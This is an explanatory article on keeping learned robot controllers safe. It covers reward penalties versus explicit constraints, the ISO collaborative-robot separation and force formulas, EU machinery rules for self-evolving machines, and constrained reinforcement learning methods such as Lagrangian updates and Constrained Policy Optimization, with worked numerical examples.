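# Learned safety constraints for robot manipulation and navigation

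## Learned controllers and the problem of keeping them safe

A robot's controller is the part of its software that turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers traditionally wrote controllers by hand, starting from equations for how the machine moves. Increasingly, they train controllers instead, on recorded examples or by trial and error, because many useful tasks, such as tidying a kitchen, are hard to write down as equations. But training does not require anyone to state what the robot must never do. Research on learned safety constraints looks for ways to hold a trained controller to rules that people set and, where nobody can write the rule as a formula, to learn the rule from what people do or say.

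### The basic terms, on two small examples

Take a wheeled robot that drives straight towards a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at no more than 0.5 m/s². Its *state*, meaning everything about the present that matters for what happens next, consists of two numbers: the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$. Its *action* is the braking $b$ that it applies, somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action. If the robot picks a new action every tenth of a second, then for as long as it is moving the dynamics are

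$$d' = d - 0.1\,v + 0.005\,b, \qquad v' = v - 0.1\,b.$$

Full braking from 1 m/s takes 2 seconds and covers exactly 1 metre. A robot that starts to brake 0.9 metres from the wall therefore hits it at about 0.3 m/s, even though it made its mistake before it touched anything.

In the second example, a robot arm carries an open cup of water across a desk, past a seated person and an open laptop. The state now includes the arm's joint angles and speeds, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the motion of the water in the cup. Much of this state is hidden from the robot's sensors, so the arm has to work from *observations*, measurements that reveal only part of the state. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a camera image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass or friction uncertain. The dynamics are uncertain too.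 In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write them in general as $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $w$ an uncontrolled disturbance, such as a bump from the person's elbow.

A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that a robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Control engineers call a policy a "feedback controller" and an action an "input". There are two main ways to learn a policy from data.

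The first is *reinforcement learning*. The designer supplies a *reward*, a number that scores each action in each state, and an algorithm tries out actions and adjusts the policy so that the scores add up to as much as possible. The usual mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, the reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend on the present state and action and not on how the robot got there. The algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected return,

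$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The second way is *imitation learning*, which trains the policy on demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, someone records an expert's observations and actions, then trains a network to predict the actions from the observations.

Two newer kinds of model build on these. A *world model* learns to predict what the robot will observe after an action, so that a policy can train or plan on predictions instead of on the real robot. A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is a large pretrained policy that maps camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup by the keyboard") to robot actions. Schoellig and colleagues note that such models easily have billions of parameters and that imitation learning is central to their training, often combined with reinforcement learning. Despite its size, a VLA model is still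 subject to the weaknesses of its training signals.

### Why a reward is not a prohibition

Suppose the arm earns 10 points for each delivered cup and loses 1 point per second. The short route, over the laptop, takes 4 seconds, and the arm spills once in a thousand trips. A detour takes 6 seconds and never causes a spill. The designer has set the penalty for a spill at 100 points. (This example uses invented figures and omits discounting.) The short route is then worth $10 - 4 - 0.1 = 5.9$ points on average, and the detour is worth 4. Reinforcement learning that works exactly as intended will therefore send the cup over the laptop, because a spill once in a thousand trips lowers the average by only 0.1 points.

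*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example by Heger that has the same structure but a larger gap. One policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and another has $310 + 2\gamma$, so the standard criterion picks the first. In the worst case, however, the first policy returns only $44 + 2\gamma$, which is 266 less than the second policy's $310 + 2\gamma$.

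The obvious fix is a bigger penalty, but the size needed depends on the spill rate. For the cup, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000 points. If the arm spilled only once in ten thousand trips, it would have to exceed 20,000. The designer usually doesn't know the rate, and the learning algorithm may not discover it either, because it estimates averages from trials. At one spill per thousand trips, the chance of no spill in 500 trips over the laptop is about 61%, and without a spill the penalty never enters the data, however large it is.

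Penalties sometimes work. García and Fernández discuss the helicopter-hovering task of the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition, where each crash carried a very large negative reward. The highest total score won, so the winner had to keep crashes down. But a computer can easily detect a crash, and everyone had thought of crashes beforehand, whereas nobody may have thought of a hazard like the laptop. The winning entry also did not learn from reward alone. Its designers started it off with networks that copied error-free teachers.

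A reward also trades goals off against each other. In a teaching example by Schoellig and colleagues, a cart on a track has to swing a pole upright and balance it, and the reward is a product of several factors. One measures how upright the pole is, and another falls from 1 at the middle of the track to 0 at its edge. This reward favors the middle without forbidding any position short of the edge, so a policy can accept a lower position factor in exchange for a higher pole factor. When they wanted the cart to stay between −1 and 2.4 on the track, they stated the limit separately, as a *constraint* (a safety rule written as a condition on the robot's states or actions), and added a component to enforce it. Their overview of methods lists the guarantees of reinforcement learning without a dynamics model as "none intrinsic".

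Training may be more dangerous than running the finished policy, because the algorithm has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common method is to choose the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. García and Fernández observe that under random exploration the robot has to visit a bad state before the algorithm can label it as bad. The wheeled robot would learn about walls by hitting them, and even then the collision would not show clearly which action was wrong, since the error could have occurred up to a metre further back. On real hardware, a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a situation from which its original plan cannot continue, as Gao and colleagues write.

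Researchers often train in simulation, where crashes do no damage. This helps a great deal, but a simulator can only produce the accidents its builders modelled. One that treats a cup and its contents as a single solid block, for example, will never show a spill. Researchers commonly vary the simulator's settings at random during training so that the policy copes with a range of conditions. Schoellig and colleagues say that this can make up for part of the mismatch with reality, but that it reduces task performance by an amount that is hard to predict.

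### Why demonstrations seldom show danger

Training a policy on human demonstrations seems like a natural way to keep a robot safe. People don't carry cups over laptops, and a policy that copies them mostly won't either, as long as the robot stays in situations like the recorded ones.

Suppose, though, that the recordings come from careful drivers who steer the wheeled robot by remote control. Each driver starts to brake 2 metres from the wall and stops half a metre short of it, which requires a deceleration of about 0.33 m/s² if the braking is even. Later, while the trained policy is driving, a camera image arrives late and the robot is 1.2 metres from the wall, still at full speed. It could stop with 20 centimetres to spare if it immediately braked at the full 0.5 m/s², but no demonstration covers this state or contains braking that hard. The network will still output a command, but nothing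 in the data makes that command likely to be right. The gap exists because the drivers were skilled enough to avoid such states, so they never demonstrated how to recover from them.

García and Fernández raise this difficulty about policies derived from demonstrations in general. The teacher's examples limit how well the learner can do, and a learner that goes beyond them to improve will meet states for which it has no example. Schoellig and colleagues make a similar point about current methods that rely heavily on learning, whose performance on real systems depends strongly on the coverage and quality of the training data. One could deliberately record people recovering from near-accidents, but this takes time and equipment and covers only the accidents somebody thought to stage.

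Behaviour cloning also copies a path without identifying the reason for it, and more recordings of the same kind would not fix this. A hundred videos of a cup being carried round the left side of a desk could reflect a rule against carrying cups over laptops, a lamp in the way, or habit. If somebody then moves the laptop to the left side, the policy may well carry the cup straight over it.

### How two research communities met

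Control theory has long stated a problem's constraints separately from the cost to be minimized. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) contrasts control theory with reinforcement learning. Control theorists start from a given model of the dynamics and prove guarantees that hold under known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning researchers start from data, which lets their methods adapt to new situations, but they mostly give up formal guarantees. Neither approach suits the arm with the cup, because nobody has a full model of the desk and learning by experiment could damage a laptop.

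García and Fernández surveyed safe reinforcement learning in 2015 to organise a scattered literature in which papers used "risk" to mean different things. They began by defining it as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, during learning, deployment, or both. This definition is broad enough to include methods that damage robots during training but end with a careful policy, as well as methods that never damage any.

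They then divided the field into two branches. In the first, researchers change the objective. Instead of the average alone, they might maximise the worst outcome, or the average subject to conditions. In the second, they keep the objective and change the exploration, either by bringing in outside knowledge or by using a measure of risk to guide the choice of actions. For the wheeled robot, the first might mean scoring a policy by its hardest collision, and the second might mean having an instructor take over whenever the robot gets too close to the wall at speed. García and Fernández themselves say the border is not sharp, because a new objective also changes which actions the learner tries. The split still matters in practice, because they found that most researchers who changed the objective aimed for a safe policy at the end of training and paid little attention to safety during training.

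Little of this literature was ready to be used on robots. Only nine of the thirty lines of work in García and Fernández's table deal with problems where both the states and the actions are continuous or very numerous, as they are for any robot arm.

By then the communities were starting to talk to each other. In 2016 the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, a central meeting of control theorists, held its first invited sessions on learning-based control. Schoellig and colleagues count 30 sessions and 182 papers from more than 100 institutions over the following decade; their paper's lead authors organise the series.

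*Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Hewing, Wabersich and colleagues, 2020) approaches the subject from the control side. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of actions under constraints, applies the first, and plans again. Traditionally, an engineer designs the controller beforehand, and its formulation stays largely unchanged in operation, however much data the machine collects. The review covers ways to improve the controller with that data while still respecting its constraints, and sorts them into three categories. It also describes a general tension between the stochastic methods of machine learning and the deterministic or worst-case methods of control (full text reprinted in Hewing's 2020 thesis, *Predictive Control of Uncertain Systems*). For example, "probably within 2 centimetres" is a normal result in machine learning, but it is awkward to use as a premise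 when proving that a controller is safe.

Brunke and colleagues asked how a robot can do its task and respect safety constraints when it has only partial knowledge of the world, and they wrote for readers from both control and reinforcement learning. They reported that publications on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens to over a thousand in the few years since the previous review. They described every method with the same three ingredients: the dynamics, a cost that defines the task, and the constraints, which a method may satisfy at one of three levels of strictness. Any of these may be partly unknown, so each is split into a part known beforehand and a part to learn from data. For a robot arm, the manufacturer's equations give the known part of the dynamics, while the effect of the weight of an object it has just picked up must be learned.

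Many of the other differences between control theory and reinforcement learning are only differences in notation. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, and the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process are another way to write $f$ with its random disturbance $w$. Brunke and colleagues write the whole problem as one optimisation, which minimises the cost, given the dynamics and the starting state, subject to the safety constraints. An ordinary Markov decision process is the same problem without the safety constraints, and this is where the two traditions had differed.

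## Turning a human safety rule into a constraint

"Don't hit anybody" is a clear rule for a person, but a controller cannot check it. It needs a quantity it can compute and a threshold to compare it with. Brunke and colleagues therefore write each safety rule as a function $c(x,u)$ of the state $x$ and the action $u$, and the robot obeys the rule at a given moment if $c(x,u) \le 0$. For the wheeled robot, "stay at least 20 cm from the wall" becomes $c = 0.2 - d$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall in metres. At half a metre, $c$ is −0.3, so the robot has 30 cm to spare. At 10 cm, $c$ is +0.1 and the robot has broken the rule. The states where $c$ is above zero make up the *failure set*.

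### The safe learning control problem

Over a run of $N$ steps, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; l_N(x_N)+\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} l_k(x_k,u_k)$$

subject to

$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k,w_k),\qquad u_k=\pi(x_k),\qquad c^j(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0 \;\text{ for every } j \text{ and } k.$$

The $l$ terms are the task cost, one for each step and one for the final state. A designer who wants the wheeled robot to park quickly half a metre from the wall could set a penalty of 0.1 points for every step, plus a final penalty for each centimetre between the robot and its parking spot. The index $j$ numbers the rules. The disturbance $w$ appears in $c$ as well as in the dynamics because a bump can make the robot break a rule even when its action alone would not have.

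Brunke and colleagues mark the known part of each function with a bar and the part to learn from data with a hat, so that $f = \bar f + \hat f$ and $c = \bar c + \hat c$. Data for the unknown part of a constraint may be the hardest to get. The robot can learn dynamics just by moving and recording what happens, but to learn a constraint it needs the value of $c$ at each recorded step, and a standard robot arm has no sensor that detects a spill.

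Brunke and colleagues also assume that the controller can measure the state, perhaps with some noise, and they leave aside how to estimate it. This is a mild assumption for a wheeled robot with a laser rangefinder, but a strong one for the arm with the cup, because no sensor tracks the water.

Many safety rules, such as the 20 cm rule or a speed limit, are limits on the state, which includes speed. Limits on the action restrict what the robot may command. For the wheeled robot they are $b - 0.5 \le 0$ and $-b \le 0$, since its brakes can slow it by at most 0.5 m/s² and cannot speed it up. Brunke and colleagues also count stability as a safety requirement, which roughly means that the robot's motion must stay close to a desired state or path, or converge to it. No single state shows whether a motion is stable. Suppose the wheeled robot parks at half a metre and then rocks back and forth by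 1 cm, then 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 cm. Its controller is unstable from the start, but the robot doesn't break the 20 cm rule until the sixth swing.

A state limit can match the wording of the rule and still detect danger too late to prevent a violation. When the robot is one metre from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, $c = 0.2 - d$ is −0.8, well within the limit, but the robot needs that whole metre to stop, so it will cross the 20 cm line whatever it does. A designer who knows the stopping distance can add it to the constraint, though few robots have a formula for it as simple as the one here. Full braking from speed $v$ covers $v^2$ metres, so the constraint becomes $c = 0.2 + v^2 - d$, and at full speed the robot has to stay at least 1.2 metres from the wall.

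### How strictly the rule has to hold

The same rule allows very different behaviour at each of Brunke and colleagues' three levels of strictness. For example, the rule might be that the arm must not touch the seated person. Let $c$ be 1 in any step with contact and 0 otherwise, and let a run last 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten steps per second.

The strictest form is a *hard* constraint, which requires $c \le 0$ at every step of every run. To prove that a policy satisfies it, the designer needs a limit on the disturbance. For example, if the person's elbow moves at no more than 2 m/s, the arm can keep far enough away to allow for that movement. Without a limit, no policy satisfies the constraint, because the person can always reach out and touch the arm.

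A *probabilistic* constraint tolerates a small chance of failure:

$$\Pr\big(c(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0\big)\ge p \quad\text{for every step } k.$$

The condition applies to each step separately, so even with $p$ at 99.9%, contact can be likely over a whole run. If the steps are independent, the chance of a 1,000-step run without any contact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. To make 99.9% of runs contact-free, the designer would need about 99.9999% per step. Real steps are not independent, since a camera that misjudges the elbow now will probably still misjudge it a tenth of a second later. A per-step figure of 99.9% could therefore mean that 99.9% of runs are contact-free, if all the failures fall in the same few runs, or that none are, if every run contains exactly one contact step at a random moment.

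The weakest level only encourages the robot to follow the rule. One way to do this is to replace $c \le 0$ with $c \le \epsilon$ and add a penalty that grows with $\epsilon$. How strictly the robot follows the rule then depends on the size of the chosen penalty, as with the penalty for a spill in the arm's reward.

The other way is to limit the expected total over a run:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k,u_k,w_k)\right]\le C_{\max}.$$

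Much of safe reinforcement learning trains policies against a budget of this kind. If the budget is an average of one contact step per run, a policy that brushes the person for one step (0.1 seconds) in every run meets it. So does a policy that never touches anyone in 95% of runs but presses against the person for 20 steps (2 seconds) in the other 5%, because $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. Most people would call the second policy much more dangerous, but the constraint does not distinguish between them.

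For the sum to work as intended, $c$ must also never be negative. If a designer used the signed distance $0.2 - d$ for the wheeled robot, 999 steps at half a metre would contribute about −300, and one step against the wall would add 0.2. The total would stay far under any sensible budget despite the contact.

Brunke and colleagues note that engineers often combine hard limits on actions with soft limits on states. The motor enforces the action limits by itself, so this arrangement may leave the rules that people care about most at the weakest level of constraint.

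### Rules that arrive as numbers

For industrial robots, committees have already done part of the work of turning safety rules into constraints. In 2016, ISO, the international standards organisation, published ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It covers four ways of working. The robot may stop when someone enters, a person may guide it by hand, the robot may keep its distance, or it may touch people but only gently.

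ISO added this material to its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in the 2025 revision. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, says it is in Part 2, which covers robot cells. The Robot Report, a trade publication, says that Part 1, which covers the robots themselves, also includes requirements from the old specification.

Keeping a distance goes by the name "speed and separation monitoring". As *Cobot Safety*, an online guide, describes it, the robot adjusts its speed to the measured distance from the person and stops if the distance falls below a minimum. That minimum has to cover everything that can happen between the moment a person comes within the sensors' view and the moment the robot stands still. The usual formula adds six lengths:

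$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

In this example, a robot arm's gripper moves towards a person at 1 m/s. The control system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the brakes then take 0.3 seconds to stop the arm. Engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s when they cannot measure the person's speed. The other values here are invented.

| Term | What it covers | In this case |
|---|---|---|
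| $S_h$ | how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | how far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | how far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | how far a hand can reach past the sensor's boundary before detection | 0.10 m |
| $Z_d$ | error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| $Z_r$ | error in the robot's own position | 0.01 m |
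| $S_p$ | minimum separation | 1.05 m |

As a constraint, this rule is $c = S_p - d$, where $d$ is now the distance between robot and person. Like the wheeled robot's $0.2 + v^2 - d$, it includes the stopping distance, so it takes effect while the robot still has room to stop. It also lets the arm work closer to the person if it slows down. At 0.5 m/s with the same brakes, $S_p$ falls to about 0.65 metres, and the arm may work 40 cm closer.

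Well over half of the 1.05 metres comes from the person's walking, so even a short delay adds considerably to the minimum distance. If a neural network that finds people in camera images takes an extra 0.2 seconds, the person and the robot together close another 0.52 metres in that time, and the minimum rises to 1.57 metres. Meeting a hard constraint at every step doesn't guarantee safety if the person moves faster than the formula assumes. Somebody who runs at 3 m/s covers 1.2 metres while the robot reacts and stops, instead of 0.64, so the robot can still hit them.

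"Power and force limiting", the approach in which the robot may touch people, starts from limits on contact force and pressure. A controller cannot wait for the collision to find out the force, so the designer has to turn the limit into something it can check beforehand, usually a speed. In a simple model, the body part acts as a spring of stiffness $k$, and $m$ is the effective mass in the collision. Setting the energy of motion equal to the energy in the compressed spring, $\tfrac12 m v^2 = F^2/2k$, gives

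$$v \le \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{mk}}.$$

With illustrative values of 100 N for the force limit, 3 kg for the mass and 30,000 N/m for the stiffness, the arm may move at 0.33 m/s. But a force that is harmless from a padded surface may be harmful from an edge, because the contact area is smaller. A force of 100 N produces a pressure of 25 N/cm² over 4 cm², but 200 N/cm² over 0.5 cm². If a robot running a learned policy picks up a screwdriver, the speed limit calculated for the empty gripper no longer protects people from the pressure.

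These rules are largely limited to factories. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 of the revised standard, does not apply to service robots or consumer products, and ISO (2025) excludes settings open to the public from Part 2. ISO (2016) notes that the principles of the older specification can be useful for other robots. Someone building an arm for a home can borrow the formula for separation distance, but would have to justify the numbers independently.

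### What European law asks of safety functions that learn

Standards of this kind describe what a safety function should achieve. A separate question is whether a manufacturer may use machine learning to provide it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets conditions for selling machines in the Union and applies from 20 January 2027. (Some sources still give 14 January. IBF Solutions traces the difference to an official correction.)

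The law defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk, such as slowing an arm when a person approaches, and whose failure could increase that risk. Manufacturers must fix the limits of these functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the machine's learning phase. The risk assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve.

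Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must meet further requirements. The control system must not cause actions outside the machine's defined task and movement space, and it must record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times. Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian news article, gives the example of a robot mower that learns as it works and must not start mowing the pavement. A movement space is easy to translate into a constraint because it is a set of positions. A defined task is harder to translate. For example, it is unclear what the defined task would be for an arm with a VLA model, which accepts any written instruction.

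The European Parliament also lists learned safety components among six categories of machinery that a third party must assess. The category covers learning that *ensures a safety function*, so a learned task policy would not by itself put an arm in it if a hand-written system handles keeping its distance. An arm that had learned when to keep its distance would probably be included. The category's limits are not entirely clear, because the law's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", and a network that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before sale may not count as self-evolving.

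The European Union's rules on AI in machinery are still changing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, took machinery out of the part of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, where the duties for high-risk systems apply directly. The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks, describes the aim as reorganising the duties without removing them, and adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

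*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece in Social Europe, seems to overstate the gap when it calls the interval a "two-year limbo" in which machinery has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The same amending law also postpones the high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery is no later than they are, and the limits on learning machines apply from January 2027. The complaint is stronger on data governance and quality management. Those duties matter for a network that has to recognise people, and for machinery they now await action by the Commission.

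### Rules that resist a formula

"Don't spill the water" is harder to turn into a constraint than "stay 20 cm from the wall". A designer might first try limiting the cup's tilt. Suppose the cup has a radius of 4 cm and the water stands 1 cm below the rim. If the cup is at rest, the water reaches the rim at a tilt of $\arctan(1/4)$, about 14°, so the designer writes $c = |\theta| - 14°$.

This constraint allows some spills and forbids some safe motions. When a cup accelerates sideways, the water surface tilts even if the cup does not, and at 2.5 m/s² it tilts by the same 14°. An arm that keeps the cup upright but accelerates faster than that will spill water while $c$ stays at −14. A waiter avoids spilling by leaning a glass into the acceleration, but the constraint forbids this if the lean exceeds 14°.

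A better version compares the cup's tilt with that of the water surface:

$$c = \left|\theta - \arctan(a/g)\right| - \arctan(h/r),$$

where $a$ is the sideways acceleration, $g$ is gravity, $h$ is the gap below the rim and $r$ is the radius. Now the controller needs to know $h$, which changes with every cup. With a gap of half a centimetre the limit drops from 14° to 7°. Even this formula holds only for steady acceleration. Water sloshes, so a series of small movements at the wrong rhythm can send it over the rim although none of them would do so alone. In Brunke and colleagues' terms, the formula could serve as the known part $\bar c$, with the effect of sloshing as the unknown part $\hat c$.

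Other rules are hard to write as constraints because they depend on what the robot has already done. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, argue that safety in manipulation involves more than avoiding collisions and staying within force thresholds. It also involves, for example, keeping the steps of a task in order. No function of the arm's position can express the rule "Don't put food on the table until you have wiped it", because the same position is forbidden before wiping and fine afterward. One can express it by adding a memory to the state, such as a variable that becomes 1 once the arm has wiped the table. Somebody has to think of that variable in advance, and the robot has to set it at the right time.

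Some researchers use the term "semantic safety" to cover misunderstood goals and constraints left out of an instruction. A rule against carrying water over a laptop is a *semantic constraint* because it depends on what the objects are. Its geometry is simple once the robot knows where the laptop is. It is harder for the robot to recognize that a flat grey rectangle is a laptop, and that the rule also covers the phone beside it, which nobody mentioned.

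### Who decides, and what gets lost

A standards committee can draw on knowledge of injuries that no single manufacturer has, but it knows nothing about the particular desk where a robot will work. Its numbers depend on assumptions, such as a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, that are no longer visible when the controller contains only the resulting minimum distance. The designer knows the brakes and sensors, and European Union law requires the manufacturer to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Only the person at the desk knows that the laptop on it holds the only copy of a thesis, but that person does not write the robot's constraints as functions of $x$ and $u$.

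Translating a rule into a constraint also loses information about how much caution the person expects. Someone who asks for no spills expects the arm to stay well away from spilling, but under the constraint $c \le 0$, values of −0.1 and −14 are equally acceptable. If the objective favors faster trips, the best policy will carry the cup right at the limit, so any error in the formula will matter on every trip. Designers can tighten the limit by a margin, but the right margin depends on how wrong the formula is, which they may not know.

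Rules from different people can also conflict. For example, a desk might be 1.5 metres wide, with a person at one end and a laptop at the other, and the user might ask the arm to stay at least half a metre from the laptop. At 1 m/s, the arm must also stay 1.05 metres from the person, which leaves no route. At half that speed, the required distance falls to 0.65 metres, which leaves a corridor 35 cm wide. With hard constraints, the conflict is detected before the arm moves because the planning problem has no solution, whereas minimising a sum of penalties would always produce a route, perhaps one too close to the person. If even the slow corridor is too narrow, the designer has to choose which rule to relax by making one constraint soft and keeping the other hard, an easy choice between a laptop and a person but one that must be made explicitly.

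## Limits on average cost in reinforcement learning

By default, a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises average return, which rare disasters barely change. García and Fernández describe three main ways to alter this objective. The designer can score a policy by its worst outcome, subtract a penalty for risk, or keep the average return and add constraints. Researchers now commonly use the third, partly because of problems with the other two.

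### Worst cases and risk penalties

The *worst-case criterion* picks the policy

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w\in\Omega_\pi} R(w),$$

where $\Omega_\pi$ contains every sequence of states and actions that can occur under $\pi$, and $R(w)$ is the return of one sequence. In Heger's example, this means giving up one point of average return to raise the worst case by 266. The criterion also seems to work for the arm with the cup. The worst trip over the laptop includes a spill and scores $10-4-100=-94$, while the detour always scores 4, so the arm takes the detour.

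Now suppose somebody could also bump the arm on the detour, once in a million trips. The worst outcome on the detour then scores $10-6-100=-96$, so under the worst-case criterion the arm goes back to carrying the cup over the laptop, where it spills a thousand times as often. If the arm can refuse the job for 0 points, it will do that instead.

Heger's learning algorithm for this criterion keeps an estimate for each action in each state. It lowers the estimate whenever an outcome is worse than expected, and never raises it. Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 on a simulated walk beside a cliff, with chance affecting each move. According to García and Fernández, he found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Heger also proposed a milder version that ignores outcomes rarer than a chosen probability. Any threshold between one in a million and one in a thousand would restore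 the detour for the cup, but a designer who doesn't know the spill rates cannot tell where to set the threshold.

A *risk-sensitive criterion* includes a number $\beta$ that sets how much the policy should avoid risk. One common form maximises

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R),$$

where the approximation holds for small $\beta$, and a negative $\beta$ penalises variation. Without the bump, the detour scores 4 at any $\beta$. By the exact formula, the route over the laptop scores 4.7 at $\beta=-0.04$ and 3.2 at $\beta=-0.05$, so a tiny change in a number with no physical meaning reverses the decision. Variation is also a poor measure of danger. An arm that spills on every trip has no variation at all, and García and Fernández note that variance counts unusually good outcomes against a policy as much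 as bad ones.

Other researchers subtract $\beta$ times the probability of ending in an error state, such as a spill, which is much like the spill penalty.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps harm out of the reward. It is a Markov decision process with one or more extra cost functions $C_i$, each with its own budget $d_i$. As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it, the task is to solve

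$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c_{i,0}+\gamma\,c_{i,1}+\gamma^2 c_{i,2}+\cdots\big]\le d_i \;\text{ for every } i,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return and $c_{i,t}$ is the cost that $C_i$ assigns to step $t$. This is the limit on expected total cost from Brunke and colleagues' weakest level of strictness, with discounting added. The discount makes a difference. At $\gamma=0.99$, a collision in step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as one in the first step.

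The usual way to solve a CMDP is the *Lagrangian method*. With a single cost, it starts by combining the reward and the cost into

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is called the multiplier. For any given policy, consider the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and a larger and larger $\lambda$ pushes $L$ down without limit. If the policy is within budget, the smallest value is at $\lambda=0$, where $L$ is just the return. So $\max_\pi\min_\lambda L$ is the original constrained problem in another form: policies over budget score minus infinity, and all others score their return.

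The useful step is to swap the order and solve $\min_\lambda\max_\pi L$ instead. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $r-\lambda c$, because $\lambda d$ is a constant. The swap normally gives only an upper bound on the achievable return. In a CMDP it is exact if policies may randomise and at least one stays strictly under budget. In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and then updating $\lambda$ from the measured cost:

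$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big).$$

The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under budget. This makes it easier to choose a penalty for spills, since the designer only has to state how many violations are acceptable on average.

For example, suppose a robot can cross a room in two ways. The fast way earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, the slow way earns 6 at no cost, and the budget for average cost is 1. If the robot takes the fast way in a fraction $p$ of its runs, its average reward is $6+4p$ and its average cost is $4p$. The budget allows $p$ to be at most $1/4$, which gives an average reward of 7. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the cost, the fast way scores $10-4\lambda$ and the slow way 6. The best policy is always fast when $\lambda<1$ and always slow when $\lambda>1$. The two tie only at $\lambda=1$, so a mixture can be optimal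 only there. This value of the multiplier is also the reward gained per unit of extra budget, since raising the budget from 1 to 2 would allow $p=1/2$ and add one point of average reward.

This policy satisfies the constraint and is optimal, yet one run in four still incurs the full cost of 4.

The same example shows why multipliers oscillate. If training starts at $\lambda=0.95$ with $\alpha=0.1$ and the algorithm finds the best policy each time, it first picks the fast way, measures a cost of 4 and raises $\lambda$ by 0.3 to 1.25. Now the slow way is better, and each measured cost of 0 lowers $\lambda$ by 0.1, to 1.15, 1.05 and 0.95, after which the cycle repeats. Over the whole of training, the robot takes the fast way exactly a quarter of the time. But training ends with only one policy from the cycle, and one time in four that policy always takes the fast way and has a cost of four times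 the budget. A neural network changes more gradually, so the swings are usually smoother, but the policy saved at the end may still exceed the limit.

### From Constrained Policy Optimization to Safety Gym

Alternating updates can produce a final policy that is within budget, but they don't guarantee that the policies used during training are. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay near the budget. This requires estimating a new policy's cost before running it, using data from the old policy. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), makes this manageable by changing the policy only slightly at each update.

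From runs of the current policy, CPO estimates the *advantage* of each action, which is how much more reward or cost it brings than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. It then looks for the new policy with the greatest reward advantage, under two conditions. The predicted cost must be within budget, and the new policy's action probabilities may differ from the old ones by at most a small amount $\delta$ on average. Achiam and colleagues proved that after such a step

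$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, over all states.

This bound can be very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. If each violation costs 1, a policy that broke the rule at every time step forever would have a discounted cost of only 100, so at these settings the bound doesn't rule out any policy. The software also solves the update step only approximately. Still, Achiam and colleagues used the method to train networks with thousands of parameters on simulated walking and running tasks, and reported that it enforced the constraints.

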